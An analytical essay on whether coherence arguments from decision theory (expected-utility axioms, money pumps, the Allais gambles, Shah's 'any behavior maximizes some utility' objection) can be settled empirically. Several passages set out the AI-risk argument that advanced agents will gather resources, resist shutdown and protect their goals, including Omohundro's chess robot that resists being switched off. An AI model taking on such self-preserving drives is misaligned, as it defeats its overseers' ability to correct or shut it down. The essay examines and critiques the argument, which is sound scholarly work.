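# Why disputes over coherence arguments resist empirical resolution

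## What coherence arguments claim and what it would mean to test them

A coherence argument is an argument that sufficiently advanced agents will act as expected-utility maximizers, because any other kind of agent would make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. The reasoning comes from economics and decision theory, where it supports a view about how a rational person ought to choose. Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used it to predict that powerful AI systems, whatever their design, will drift toward this pattern of choice, and that the pattern is dangerous. Critics of the prediction dispute both the proofs and the claims about how real systems behave. But much of the disagreement is about whether the mathematics of preference and utility captures what people mean by "rational", "agent" or "goal-directed", and that part has proved very hard to settle with evidence.

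### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The formal theory starts from a finite set of outcomes, such as receiving an apple, a pear or a quince. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as "an apple with probability 0.3, otherwise a quince" or "a pear for certain". An agent's preferences are a relation ≽ between lotteries, where L ≽ M means that the agent regards L as at least as good as M. The agent strictly prefers L to M, written L ≻ M, if L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between L and M.

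A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose an apple has utility 1, a pear 0.6 and a quince 0. A coin toss between a pear and a quince has expected utility 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. A one-in-four chance of an apple, with a quince otherwise, has expected utility 0.25, so an expected-utility maximizer chooses the coin toss.

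The classic argument that people's choices should follow this recipe comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Levine (2026) gives a compact modern version in *Math for AI Safety*, based on four axioms. Below, pL + (1−p)N means the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
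- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If L ≻ M, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N for every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N.

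Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u such that L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), where the sums run over all outcomes ω. Results of this form are called representation theorems.

The proof constructs u from the agent's preferences. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome (the apple) and 0 to the worst (the quince). For any outcome in between, the axioms imply that there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the apple with probability p and the quince otherwise. The outcome's utility is p, so if the agent is indifferent between a pear and a gamble with a 60% chance of the apple, u(pear) = 0.6. By independence, that gamble can replace the pear in any larger lottery without changing how the agent ranks the lottery. Replacing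 every intermediate outcome in this way reduces each lottery to a gamble between the apple and the quince. The agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the apple, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. Because the choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, u is unique only up to replacing it by au + b with a > 0, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The theorem concerns how preferences can be described, so an agent may satisfy its axioms without ever computing a utility. It also includes nothing about trades, losses or exploitation, so explaining why a machine would satisfy the axioms takes a further argument.

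### A money pump with numbers

Money pumps are the usual further argument. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and such preferences need not be silly. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defense of this kind of reasoning, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can tell one lump from three, however, and prefers three because of a sweet tooth. If A, B and C are one, two and three lumps, the preferences form a circle.

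Suppose the agent starts with A and a dollar, and is willing to pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers.

| Offer | Agent then holds | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | $1.00 |
| Swap A for C, one penny | C | $0.99 |
| Swap C for B, one penny | B | $0.98 |
| Swap B for A, one penny | A | $0.97 |

The agent made every trade willingly and now holds A again, but is three cents poorer. After thirty-three rounds, it has A and one cent left. This is a dominated strategy, because refusing every offer would have been better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

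The simple pump fails against an agent that knows all three offers in advance, because the agent can reason backward. If it held B at the last offer, it would pay for A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with A minus some pennies, and it prefers C to that. So it makes the first trade, keeps C and stops. Gustafsson repairs the pump by asking for the money at the start. The agent holds A and is first offered the chance to pay a penny, keep A and end the dealing. If it declines, it may swap A for B, and if it declines that, it may swap A for C. At the last offer it would choose C over A. Foreseeing this, it would choose B over C at the middle offer. The first choice is therefore between A minus a penny and B, and the agent prefers A minus a penny. It pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers.

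The repaired money pump still has premises that someone might deny. One is that an agent with a strict preference is always willing to pay at least a tiny amount to get what it prefers. Another is that only the options still open should guide a choice, which an agent that sticks to earlier plans would reject. Gustafsson defends both premises and finds what he considers compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Unlike the representation theorem, which needs only its axioms, these arguments depend on premises about agents.

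### The argument about AI, step by step

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as expected-utility maximizers.
4. Agents of that kind will be goal-directed: they will bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances.
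5. For almost any goal, a capable goal-directed agent has reason to gather resources, avoid being switched off and keep its goal from changing.
6. So advanced artificial agents will be dangerous unless their designers take great care over what they aim at.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro first assembled the argument in a 2007 paper, whose appendix tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith 2008) summarizes the result: an agent that does not behave as though it maximizes the expectation of some utility function can lose unlimited resources without compensation. In part of the argument, a bookie exploits an agent that overvalues a gamble between two goods. The bookie sells the agent the gamble, waits for the outcome, buys back whichever good comes up for less on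 average than the gamble sold for, and repeats. Smith admires how few axioms the argument needs, but notes that it presupposes something like money and agents willing to spend it to reach states they prefer.

The most distinctive part of Omohundro's case is his explanation of why machines would remove their own vulnerabilities. Rivals in a market exploit one another's irrationalities, and so do competing species, but Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that this creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses currently being exploited. A system able to rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness and remove it in advance, if doing so took few enough resources. In the limit, it would behave as a rational economic agent. He illustrates the danger with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so it places a very low value on being switched off and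 will resist it. It will also try to acquire more computers, because they would let it play more chess. Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

The version that many people in AI safety know best is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. It begins with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and who pays a penny to end up with the slice they started with. In another example, a hospital administrator who wants only to save lives must act as if every life had the same price, say $500,000, because otherwise the same money could be moved around to save more people. The administrator need not have any such figure in mind. Similarly, someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of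 tails will trade one apple for 0.8 of an apple whichever way it lands, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04. Yudkowsky's case rests on many separate results that link avoiding some self-defeating pattern to some piece of expected-utility theory, and he knows of no rival theory with comparable support.

His conclusion is more guarded than its reputation suggests. He grants that his demonstrations are not proofs and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. As an interim answer, he proposes that a very capable machine would look to us approximately like an expected-utility maximizer if we could not catch it acting on circular preferences.

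Every inference on the list is disputed. Critics deny that any theorem establishes the first premise, chiefly because an agent may have preferential gaps, pairs of options between which it has neither a preference nor indifference. The premise that advanced agents avoid dominated strategies is disputed because an agent with inconsistent preferences may not correct them. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Katja Grace, AI Impacts lists the conditions for a system to reform itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the realistic losses must be large enough to matter to it, and the prospect of loss must move it to become consistent (it might instead conclude that losing the money was fine). AI Impacts infers that some pressure toward coherence exists, possibly so weak that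 it often makes no difference.

The same page argues that coherence tends to lead to goal-directedness but cannot logically require it, since every history of behavior fits some utility function. For example, if a creature trades red balls for blue ones at rates varying between ten and fifteen, it will more plausibly become consistent by settling on a rate of about twelve than by acquiring a wish to ride a dolphin, and it will then waste less effort working against itself. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is a judgment of plausibility about "goal-directed", a term the page explains only intuitively.

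### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Disputes over coherence arguments involve at least three questions, which need different kinds of answers. Treating these disputes as all of one kind causes much confusion.

A mathematician or a proof-checking program can answer the question of proof, which is whether a theorem follows from its axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does, and no discovery about how people or machines choose could change that. The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms, so an agent that violates the independence axiom is not a counterexample.

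Whether a given system satisfies the axioms is a question of fact, and answering it requires observing the system. The answer may vary between systems, and a single system may satisfy the axioms when it trades fruit but not when it chooses between medical treatments.

Another question is definitional adequacy, or whether the axioms capture what people meant by "rational" or "agent". Suppose an experimenter finds that the coffee drinker has circular preferences. Gustafsson would conclude that the drinker's preferences are irrational. A critic could accept the same finding and the same theorem but conclude that transitivity is too strict a requirement for people with limited palates.

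Writers can easily slide from one question to another. A writer may prove something about agents that satisfy the axioms and then conclude that future machines will be like that, which is an empirical claim. Or a psychologist may show that people violate an axiom and conclude that rationality doesn't require it. The word "rational" also makes it easy to confuse two questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires of an agent, while the argument about AI depends on a forecast of what advanced agents will do. An agent may fail to meet a genuine requirement of rationality, and AI Impacts tries to list the conditions under which it would come to meet it.

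### Carnap on replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum, for some purpose. He gave the fullest philosophical account of this procedure in 1950. In coherence arguments, the explicandum is "rational" or "agent", and the explicatum is "has preferences that satisfy the four axioms".

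The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists Carnap's four criteria for an explicatum in his order: similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. An explicatum is fruitful if it figures in many general statements, which are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. Simplicity matters less than the other three criteria. Expected-utility theory is very exact. It is also simple, with four short conditions and one formula, and it is fruitful if we count theorems, since economics and game theory use it widely.

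The difficulty is similarity, because the axioms and the ordinary concept of agency classify some cases differently. An agent indifferent between all lotteries satisfies all the axioms (give each outcome the same utility), yet hardly anyone would call it a model of agency. The coffee drinker violates them over a spoonful of sugar but otherwise seems sensible. Such mismatches are not enough to reject an explication, because Carnap allowed an explicatum to depart from ordinary usage when the departure was useful. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on him recounts, was the whale. The everyday concept of a fish once covered whales, and biologists found it more useful to exclude them. A defender of the axioms can say the same of excluding the coffee drinker, and a critic can reply that this time the loss is too great. The Stanford Encyclopedia of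 Philosophy concludes that no explicatum is the correct one. People can only compare candidates for a purpose, and they must do so in a language outside the candidates.

Levine compares the definition of an agent as a utility maximizer with a competing definition from theoretical neuroscience, in which an agent is an active predictor. Its goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to bring those observations about. For example, a creature that assigns nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Levine shows that the two definitions can be partly translated into each other by treating the logarithm of the goal distribution as utility, but the active predictor also values information for its own sake. Both definitions are exact, but if a system's behavior fits them about equally well,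 the choice between them depends on what one wants to use the word "agent" for.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. The objection has real force here because people who worry about advanced AI want to know whether it will be goal-directed and dangerous in the ordinary sense, and a theorem about preference relations doesn't answer that question until someone translates it back into ordinary terms. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, concedes the point and describes three ways in which a formal result can still help with the informal question. First, trying to state the informal claim exactly often shows that it was ambiguous or incomplete. Second, if the formal concept has matched the informal one in other cases, that is some reason to expect a match in the new one. Third, one can turn the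 formal proof back into ordinary words and see whether it is still convincing.

Coherence arguments offer an example of each. Trying to define "exploitable" precisely showed that the word means little until one says whether the agent knows the offers in advance. Yudkowsky's pizza story puts a formal argument in everyday words, and most readers find it convincing about pizza. The appeal to past matches is the weak spot, because the familiar cases are people, firms and simple games, while the new case is a machine that nobody has built. Maher also points out that an explication can fail, even though a stipulated definition cannot be wrong. For instance, it may run two concepts together, or differ from the old concept in ways that keep it from serving the same purpose. Critics make both charges against the use of "rational" in the argument about AI.

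### What an experiment can reach

Whether a system's choices are transitive is a factual question that an experiment can test directly. An experimenter can offer the system A against B, B against C, and C against A, repeating each choice enough times to rule out slips and changes in preference. If the choices consistently form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, the system violates transitivity for those options.

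Even this result depends on what counts as the same option. The agent in the repaired pump might insist that it never wanted "A minus a penny when it could have kept A for free", and that this differs from A minus a penny. If every difference in circumstances makes a new outcome, no sequence of choices violates any requirement. Gustafsson blocks this defence with a rule that treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. But the rule puts a judgment about rationality into the description of the options before the first trial begins. Most experimenters make that judgment without comment, and it is usually harmless, but it may not be when the dispute is about what rationality requires.

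An experiment can bear only indirectly on whether a definition is adequate, most likely by showing whether it is fruitful, that is, useful for stating general laws. Suppose that researchers tested many AI systems and found that the more closely a system's choices fitted the axioms, the more often it resisted shutdown or gathered resources it did not need for the task. "Satisfies the axioms" would then be part of an empirical law, and the case for using it as the meaning of "agent" in discussions of risk would be stronger. If no such pattern appeared, the case would be weaker. Either way, the data would not determine how much fruitfulness should count against similarity to the existing concept. Carnap left that open, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he also did not say how to count general statements, although trivial variations can multiply any of them endlessly.

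Around 2000, astronomers kept finding bodies that orbit the sun and resemble the known planets, but they had no agreed definition of "planet" with which to classify them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted one that requires, among other things, that a planet has cleared the neighborhood around its orbit, and Pluto was no longer classified as a planet. The observations had made the old word awkward to use, and they showed which bodies met each proposed condition. But they could not show that clearing an orbit is part of what "planet" means, which the union's members settled by adopting the definition.

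## The Allais gambles and whether people's choices can refute an axiom

In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some imaginary gambles. Savage was there to present his axioms of rational choice, and his answers violated one of them (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*). Savage later decided that his answers had been wrong, while Allais blamed the axiom. They agreed about the mathematics and about what Savage had chosen, so the episode is a good test of whether choices can count against a norm.

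### Two pairs of gambles

Allais set the prizes in millions of French francs. Savage restated them in dollars in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), first published in 1954. The person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then separately between Gambles 3 and 4.

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
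| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Savage explains why both choices appeal to people. When a large fortune is certain, the chance of a much larger one does not seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. But a 10% chance of winning seems nearly equal to an 11% chance, so people choose the bigger prize.

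Caution alone cannot explain this pattern. Suppose a cautious person assigns utility 0 to nothing, 0.95 to $500,000 and 1 to $2,500,000. Gamble 1 then has expected utility 0.95 and Gamble 2 has 0.9455, so this person takes the certain fortune. But Gamble 3 has 0.1045 and Gamble 4 has 0.10, so the same person should also take Gamble 3. Other utilities do no better. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

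u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000),

which contradicts the earlier result.

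The axiom at issue is independence, which says that a preference between two lotteries should not change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, rewrites the gambles to make the conflict visible. Let L be $500,000 for certain, and let M be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Gamble 1 gives an 11% chance of L and Gamble 2 an 11% chance of M, and both pay $500,000 in the other 89% of cases. Gambles 3 and 4 give the same 11% chances of L and M, but pay nothing in the other 89%. Under independence, someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Mongin adds that this rewriting assumes a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances, so a determined defender of independence could reject that assumption instead.

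### Savage's revision and Allais's reply

Savage reconsidered his answers by imagining a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Savage's choice makes no difference in either pair. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where the two pairs are identical. He would not give up an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, so he now preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to Gamble 4, but he wrote that in reversing his preference "I have corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because a total of $2,228.41 feels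 hardly different, but who then realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

Savage accepted that his axioms could be challenged. He wrote that anyone who still holds both of the original preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. There was a precedent for revising a principle in this way. Early writers on probability held that the best gamble is the one with the highest average winnings. By that rule, a merchant who insures a ship is foolish, since the insurer expects to profit from the deal. But everyone agrees that buying insurance is not foolish, and in the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed replacing average winnings with expected utility.

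Allais believed his gambles showed that rational people need not maximize expected utility, just as insurance had shown that they need not maximize average winnings. Economists later came to treat his example mainly as evidence about how people behave, but Mongin shows from the conference records and Allais's writings that Allais was arguing about how a rational person should choose. Allais defined a rational person as one who ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and prefers a gamble that offers better chances of better prizes. Choosing Gambles 1 and 4 breaks none of these rules. He also proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", which meant observing the choices of people already thought rational on other grounds. He said that very prudent people who understood probability would choose Gambles 1 and 4. One of his reasons was the value of certainty.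 Another, which directly denies independence, was that the chances within a gamble affect one another's value, so that eleven chances of winning $500,000 are worth something different when the other eighty-nine also pay.

Savage's and Allais's responses both fit the data. If someone chooses Gambles 1 and 4, either rationality does not require independence or that person is not choosing rationally. Savage concluded that he himself had chosen irrationally, while Allais concluded that rationality does not require independence. Both conclusions would remain open even if a million more people made the same choices. Savage had already conceded that real people often and flagrantly depart from his theory, so he would have had no reason to be troubled by a survey showing that they do.

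Dietrich and colleagues looked for a mistake that led Savage to prefer Gamble 4, since finding one might break the tie. They found nothing that most people would recognize as a mistake. He knew the prizes and the chances, made no slip in reasoning and did not act against his better judgment, but he later pictured the gambles differently. The original description makes it natural to compare a 10% chance with an 11% chance, while the table of tickets draws attention to the risk of getting nothing on ticket 1. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage endorsed his later preference because he approved of the picture he had when he formed it, which was also the picture he had built his theory on.

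The table is not a neutral restatement of the gambles either. If Gambles 3 and 4 used separate draws from separate sets of tickets, no ticket would give the same prize whichever gamble someone chose. Anyone who treats the two arrangements as the same choice must already accept that only the prizes and their probabilities matter.

### Asking people whether they want to obey the axiom

Savage's own test was whether a preference survives deliberation, and experimenters can apply it to other people. MacCrimmon made an early attempt in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968). He gave participants decisions designed to make them violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them and then let them change their answers.

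In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would change people's answers to Allais's questions. At first, 17 of the 29 participants (59%), answering about imaginary money, made the same choices Savage first had, which violated the axiom. These 17 then read an argument for the axiom from a fictional "Dr. S". The others, whose choices had been consistent with the axiom, read an argument for Allais's choices from a fictional "Dr. A". Everyone then answered again. Dietrich and colleagues report that most people in both groups kept their original answers, and that Dr. A was slightly more persuasive than Dr. S. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance.

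Nielsen and Rehbeck ran the most elaborate of these experiments, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They paid people for their decisions and asked them about the axioms before presenting any gambles. The main study had 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, who earned about $14 each.

In the first stage, participants saw rules drawn as patterns of colored circles, each standing for an unknown lottery. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a relevant choice for them or to choose for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence, for example, says that someone who prefers L to M should prefer the mixture containing M to the one containing L. If people accepted rules only to please the experimenter or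 to save effort, they should have accepted the opposites too.

Next, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken many of these choices from earlier work because people tended to violate the axioms when making them. In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

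Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%. But 75% of those who accepted independence then violated it at least once, and across all six axioms, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online study of independence with 500 people. The table shows what participants did about the conflicts, as percentages of violations; one person could account for several.

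| Rule | Violations | Left in conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

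Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes, though they do not claim this of violations in general. The combined figures support this conclusion, since participants who settled a conflict sided with the axiom 79% of the time. Participants changed their choices in 66% of 41 transitivity violations. But they revised their choices to fit the axiom, as Savage did, in only about a third of the violations of independence, the axiom that Allais attacked.

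### From endorsement to a standard

If we take the results at face value, most people want to satisfy independence. Whether we should conclude that independence is the right standard depends partly on how good their endorsements are as evidence.

People may endorse an axiom because of how it is presented. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, distinguishes experiments that present axioms in the abstract, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, from experiments that confront people directly with their own choices. Slovic and Tversky used the direct method, and most of their participants did not change their minds. An abstract rule about colored circles is easy to like, partly because nothing on the screen shows which appealing choices it would rule out. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell whether people who did not endorse a rule rejected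 it or failed to understand it, and people who did endorse it may also have misunderstood it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's list of rules also had no attractive alternative to independence. The opposite rules were deliberately unappealing, so participants' preference for the axioms shows that they were reading the rules, but it shows little about how independence would fare against a rule such as "follow independence unless one of the options is certain". Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest adding weaker versions of the axioms in future work. Participants also did not hear Allais's reasons.

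Another worry is that participants defer to the experimenter, especially when an expert explains to them why they have gone wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck think that these participants might change their answers out of embarrassment. In their own design, people confront a rule that they chose themselves and are not steered toward any particular way of resolving the conflict. Few participants accepted the opposites of the rules, which is good evidence that deference did not drive the first stage. In the last stage, however, online participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit its opposite, an absurd rule, in 31% of violations too. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers online and to the similarity of the two rules. They may be right, but revisions that favor neither rule provide little evidence for independence.

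The online study also measured how reflective people were, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. This is some evidence against the idea that careful thought leads people to independence. But it is only a correlation, and people who better understood the instructions were more likely to accept the axiom initially.

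Better experiments could fix many of these problems, but even if they found that 95% of well-informed people endorsed independence, that would not show that the axiom is correct. Dietrich and colleagues imagine a much larger study that confirmed Slovic and Tversky's results, and they argue that Savage would not have accepted it as a refutation. He thought of his principle as something like a rule of logic, and an invalid argument does not become valid because most people keep accepting it. Anyone who defends independence this way cannot then establish it by showing that most people endorse it.

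The economist Itzhak Gilboa, as Dietrich and colleagues report his view, defines behavior as rational for a given person if that person does not wish to change it after seeing it analyzed. We could then learn directly from experiments of this kind what is rational, but only for one person at a time. Independence would be a standard for the participants who changed their choices but not for those who dropped the rule. This is a coherent way to use the word "rational", but it gives up the universal standard that Savage wanted, and someone who wants that standard will reply that Gilboa is answering a different question.

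The best defense of these experiments is that considered judgment is the only evidence anyone has about norms, since no instrument detects what people ought to prefer. Savage said that one can indicate the intuitive appeal of an assumption but not prove it, and that deduction is usually of little help in choosing between a principle and an intuition that conflicts with it. The case against ranking gambles by average winnings rested on a shared judgment about insurance. Even a money pump counts against a pattern of preference only if we judge that being open to exploitation is a defect.

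I think this defense is right about where the evidence has to come from. But counting endorsements need not settle the matter, because people make considered judgments about both principles and cases, and in the Allais gambles these judgments conflict. In the laboratory, participants left almost half of their conflicts with independence unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs that tiredness was part of the reason. They also cite an argument by Gilboa and two colleagues that someone can reasonably keep a general rule while making an exception to it. If so, some of these participants may have been expressing a settled view.

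Mongin recommends experiments that record participants' reasons and give more weight to the choices of people who can justify them by general rules they are willing to defend. This would filter out careless answers, but the experimenter still needs a test of who counts as rational. The result is circular if the test includes independence, and if it doesn't, Savage's side can object that the test lets in people who are not fully rational.

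Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, makes a more modest claim for expected-utility analysis by treating it as an argument from analogy. The analysis compares a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may be convincing for some decisions and not for others. This view is attractive for medical or career choices, where the probabilities aren't given. It helps less with the dispute between Savage and Allais, because the gambles they disagree about are already a pure game of chance.

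## The objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function

Savage and Allais disagreed about the independence axiom, but both assumed that someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 violates it. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that observed behavior never has to count as a violation, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Someone who predicts only that an advanced AI system will maximize expected utility has therefore predicted nothing about what the system will do.

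### The twitching robot

Suppose a system acts at a series of moments. Its history h at any moment is everything that has happened so far, including its own actions, and its policy π is a rule that gives its next action for every possible history. Shah's construction, which others had used before him, assigns a utility to each pair of a history and an action:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

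The total utility is the sum over all moments. Since the system always does what its policy prescribes, it receives 1 at every moment, and no other policy can achieve a higher total.

A robot lies on the floor and twitches left, left, then right. A utility function can assign 3 to that sequence and 2 or less to every other sequence. The robot perfectly maximizes expected utility under this function, although it has no model of the world and calculates nothing.

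The construction needs an adjustment if actions affect how long the system lasts. If the robot's third twitch breaks its motor, skipping that twitch would lose 1 unit of utility but could let the robot collect 1 at each of a thousand later moments, so its actual policy would no longer be the best. Setting utility to 0 forever after the first departure from the policy solves this. If a random-number generator drives the robot, an observer can wait to see what it does and give utility 1 to that exact history.

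Shah agrees that a very capable machine that tried to twitch as much as possible over its lifetime could be dangerous, because a breakdown would prevent future twitches and it would have reason to secure spare parts and power. The robot on the floor has no such reason. If someone unplugs it, the observer can choose a utility function that favors being unplugged at that moment.

Money pumps don't refute the construction either. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discusses a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler has circular preferences and has wasted $150 if the outcomes are cities, but may just like round trips if the outcomes are whole journeys. A person who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 can also be consistent if they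 treat "nothing, after turning down a certain $500,000" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing".

### What follows from the construction

The twitching robot maximizes expected utility for some function, but it doesn't gather resources or resist shutdown. Predicting those behaviors from utility maximization therefore requires a further premise about what the agent cares about. Shah attacks a version of the argument that starts only from the premise that a system is highly intelligent. He replies that a system could in principle predict the world superbly and never use its predictions to choose actions.

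He also offers a thought experiment. Suppose the universe were deterministic and an AI system could predict it perfectly. The system would not need probabilities, so most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would not apply, and their theorem would require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. It would be very odd if transitivity alone implied that the system would take over the world. But if advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too, so the danger must come from something other than the theorem.

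Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and he did not conclude that advanced AI will be safe. He also expected a system that explicitly represents its utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits inside a machine must be fairly simple. When developers train a system by rewarding results, there is another good reason to expect it to care about outcomes, because the training penalizes it for going around in circles. But that reason comes from facts about training, which a skeptic can examine without discussing the axioms.

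### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works for any set of outcomes. Whoever applies it decides whether an outcome is a piece of fruit, the state of the world at one moment or an entire history of the universe. Shah's construction depends on defining outcomes as entire histories.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, later objected that it is "wildly misleading" to say that all behavior can be rationalized as expected-utility maximization. Shah replied that the claim that a system maximizes expected utility does have content if one knows its full counterfactual behavior, including what it would choose in situations that never arise. The set of outcomes must also stay fixed, because the 0/1 function, which covers every possible history, fits even the full counterfactual behavior.

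Suppose the only outcomes are A, B and C, described the same way whatever the circumstances, and the system would strictly choose one from each pair. There are eight possible patterns of choice. Six correspond to a ranking, and so to a utility function. The other two are circular, so the claim that the system maximizes a utility function rules them out. The proportion of patterns that fit a utility function shrinks quickly as outcomes are added.

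| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible patterns of strict choice | Patterns that fit a utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million |

With ten outcomes, only about one pattern of choices in ten million fits a utility function, and including choices between lotteries would exclude more patterns. Shah thought his main point still held, though he might retitle his essay to say that coherence arguments don't imply AI risk. He asked how his opponents, who were reasoning abstractly about future systems, could know the counterfactual behavior of a machine nobody had built.

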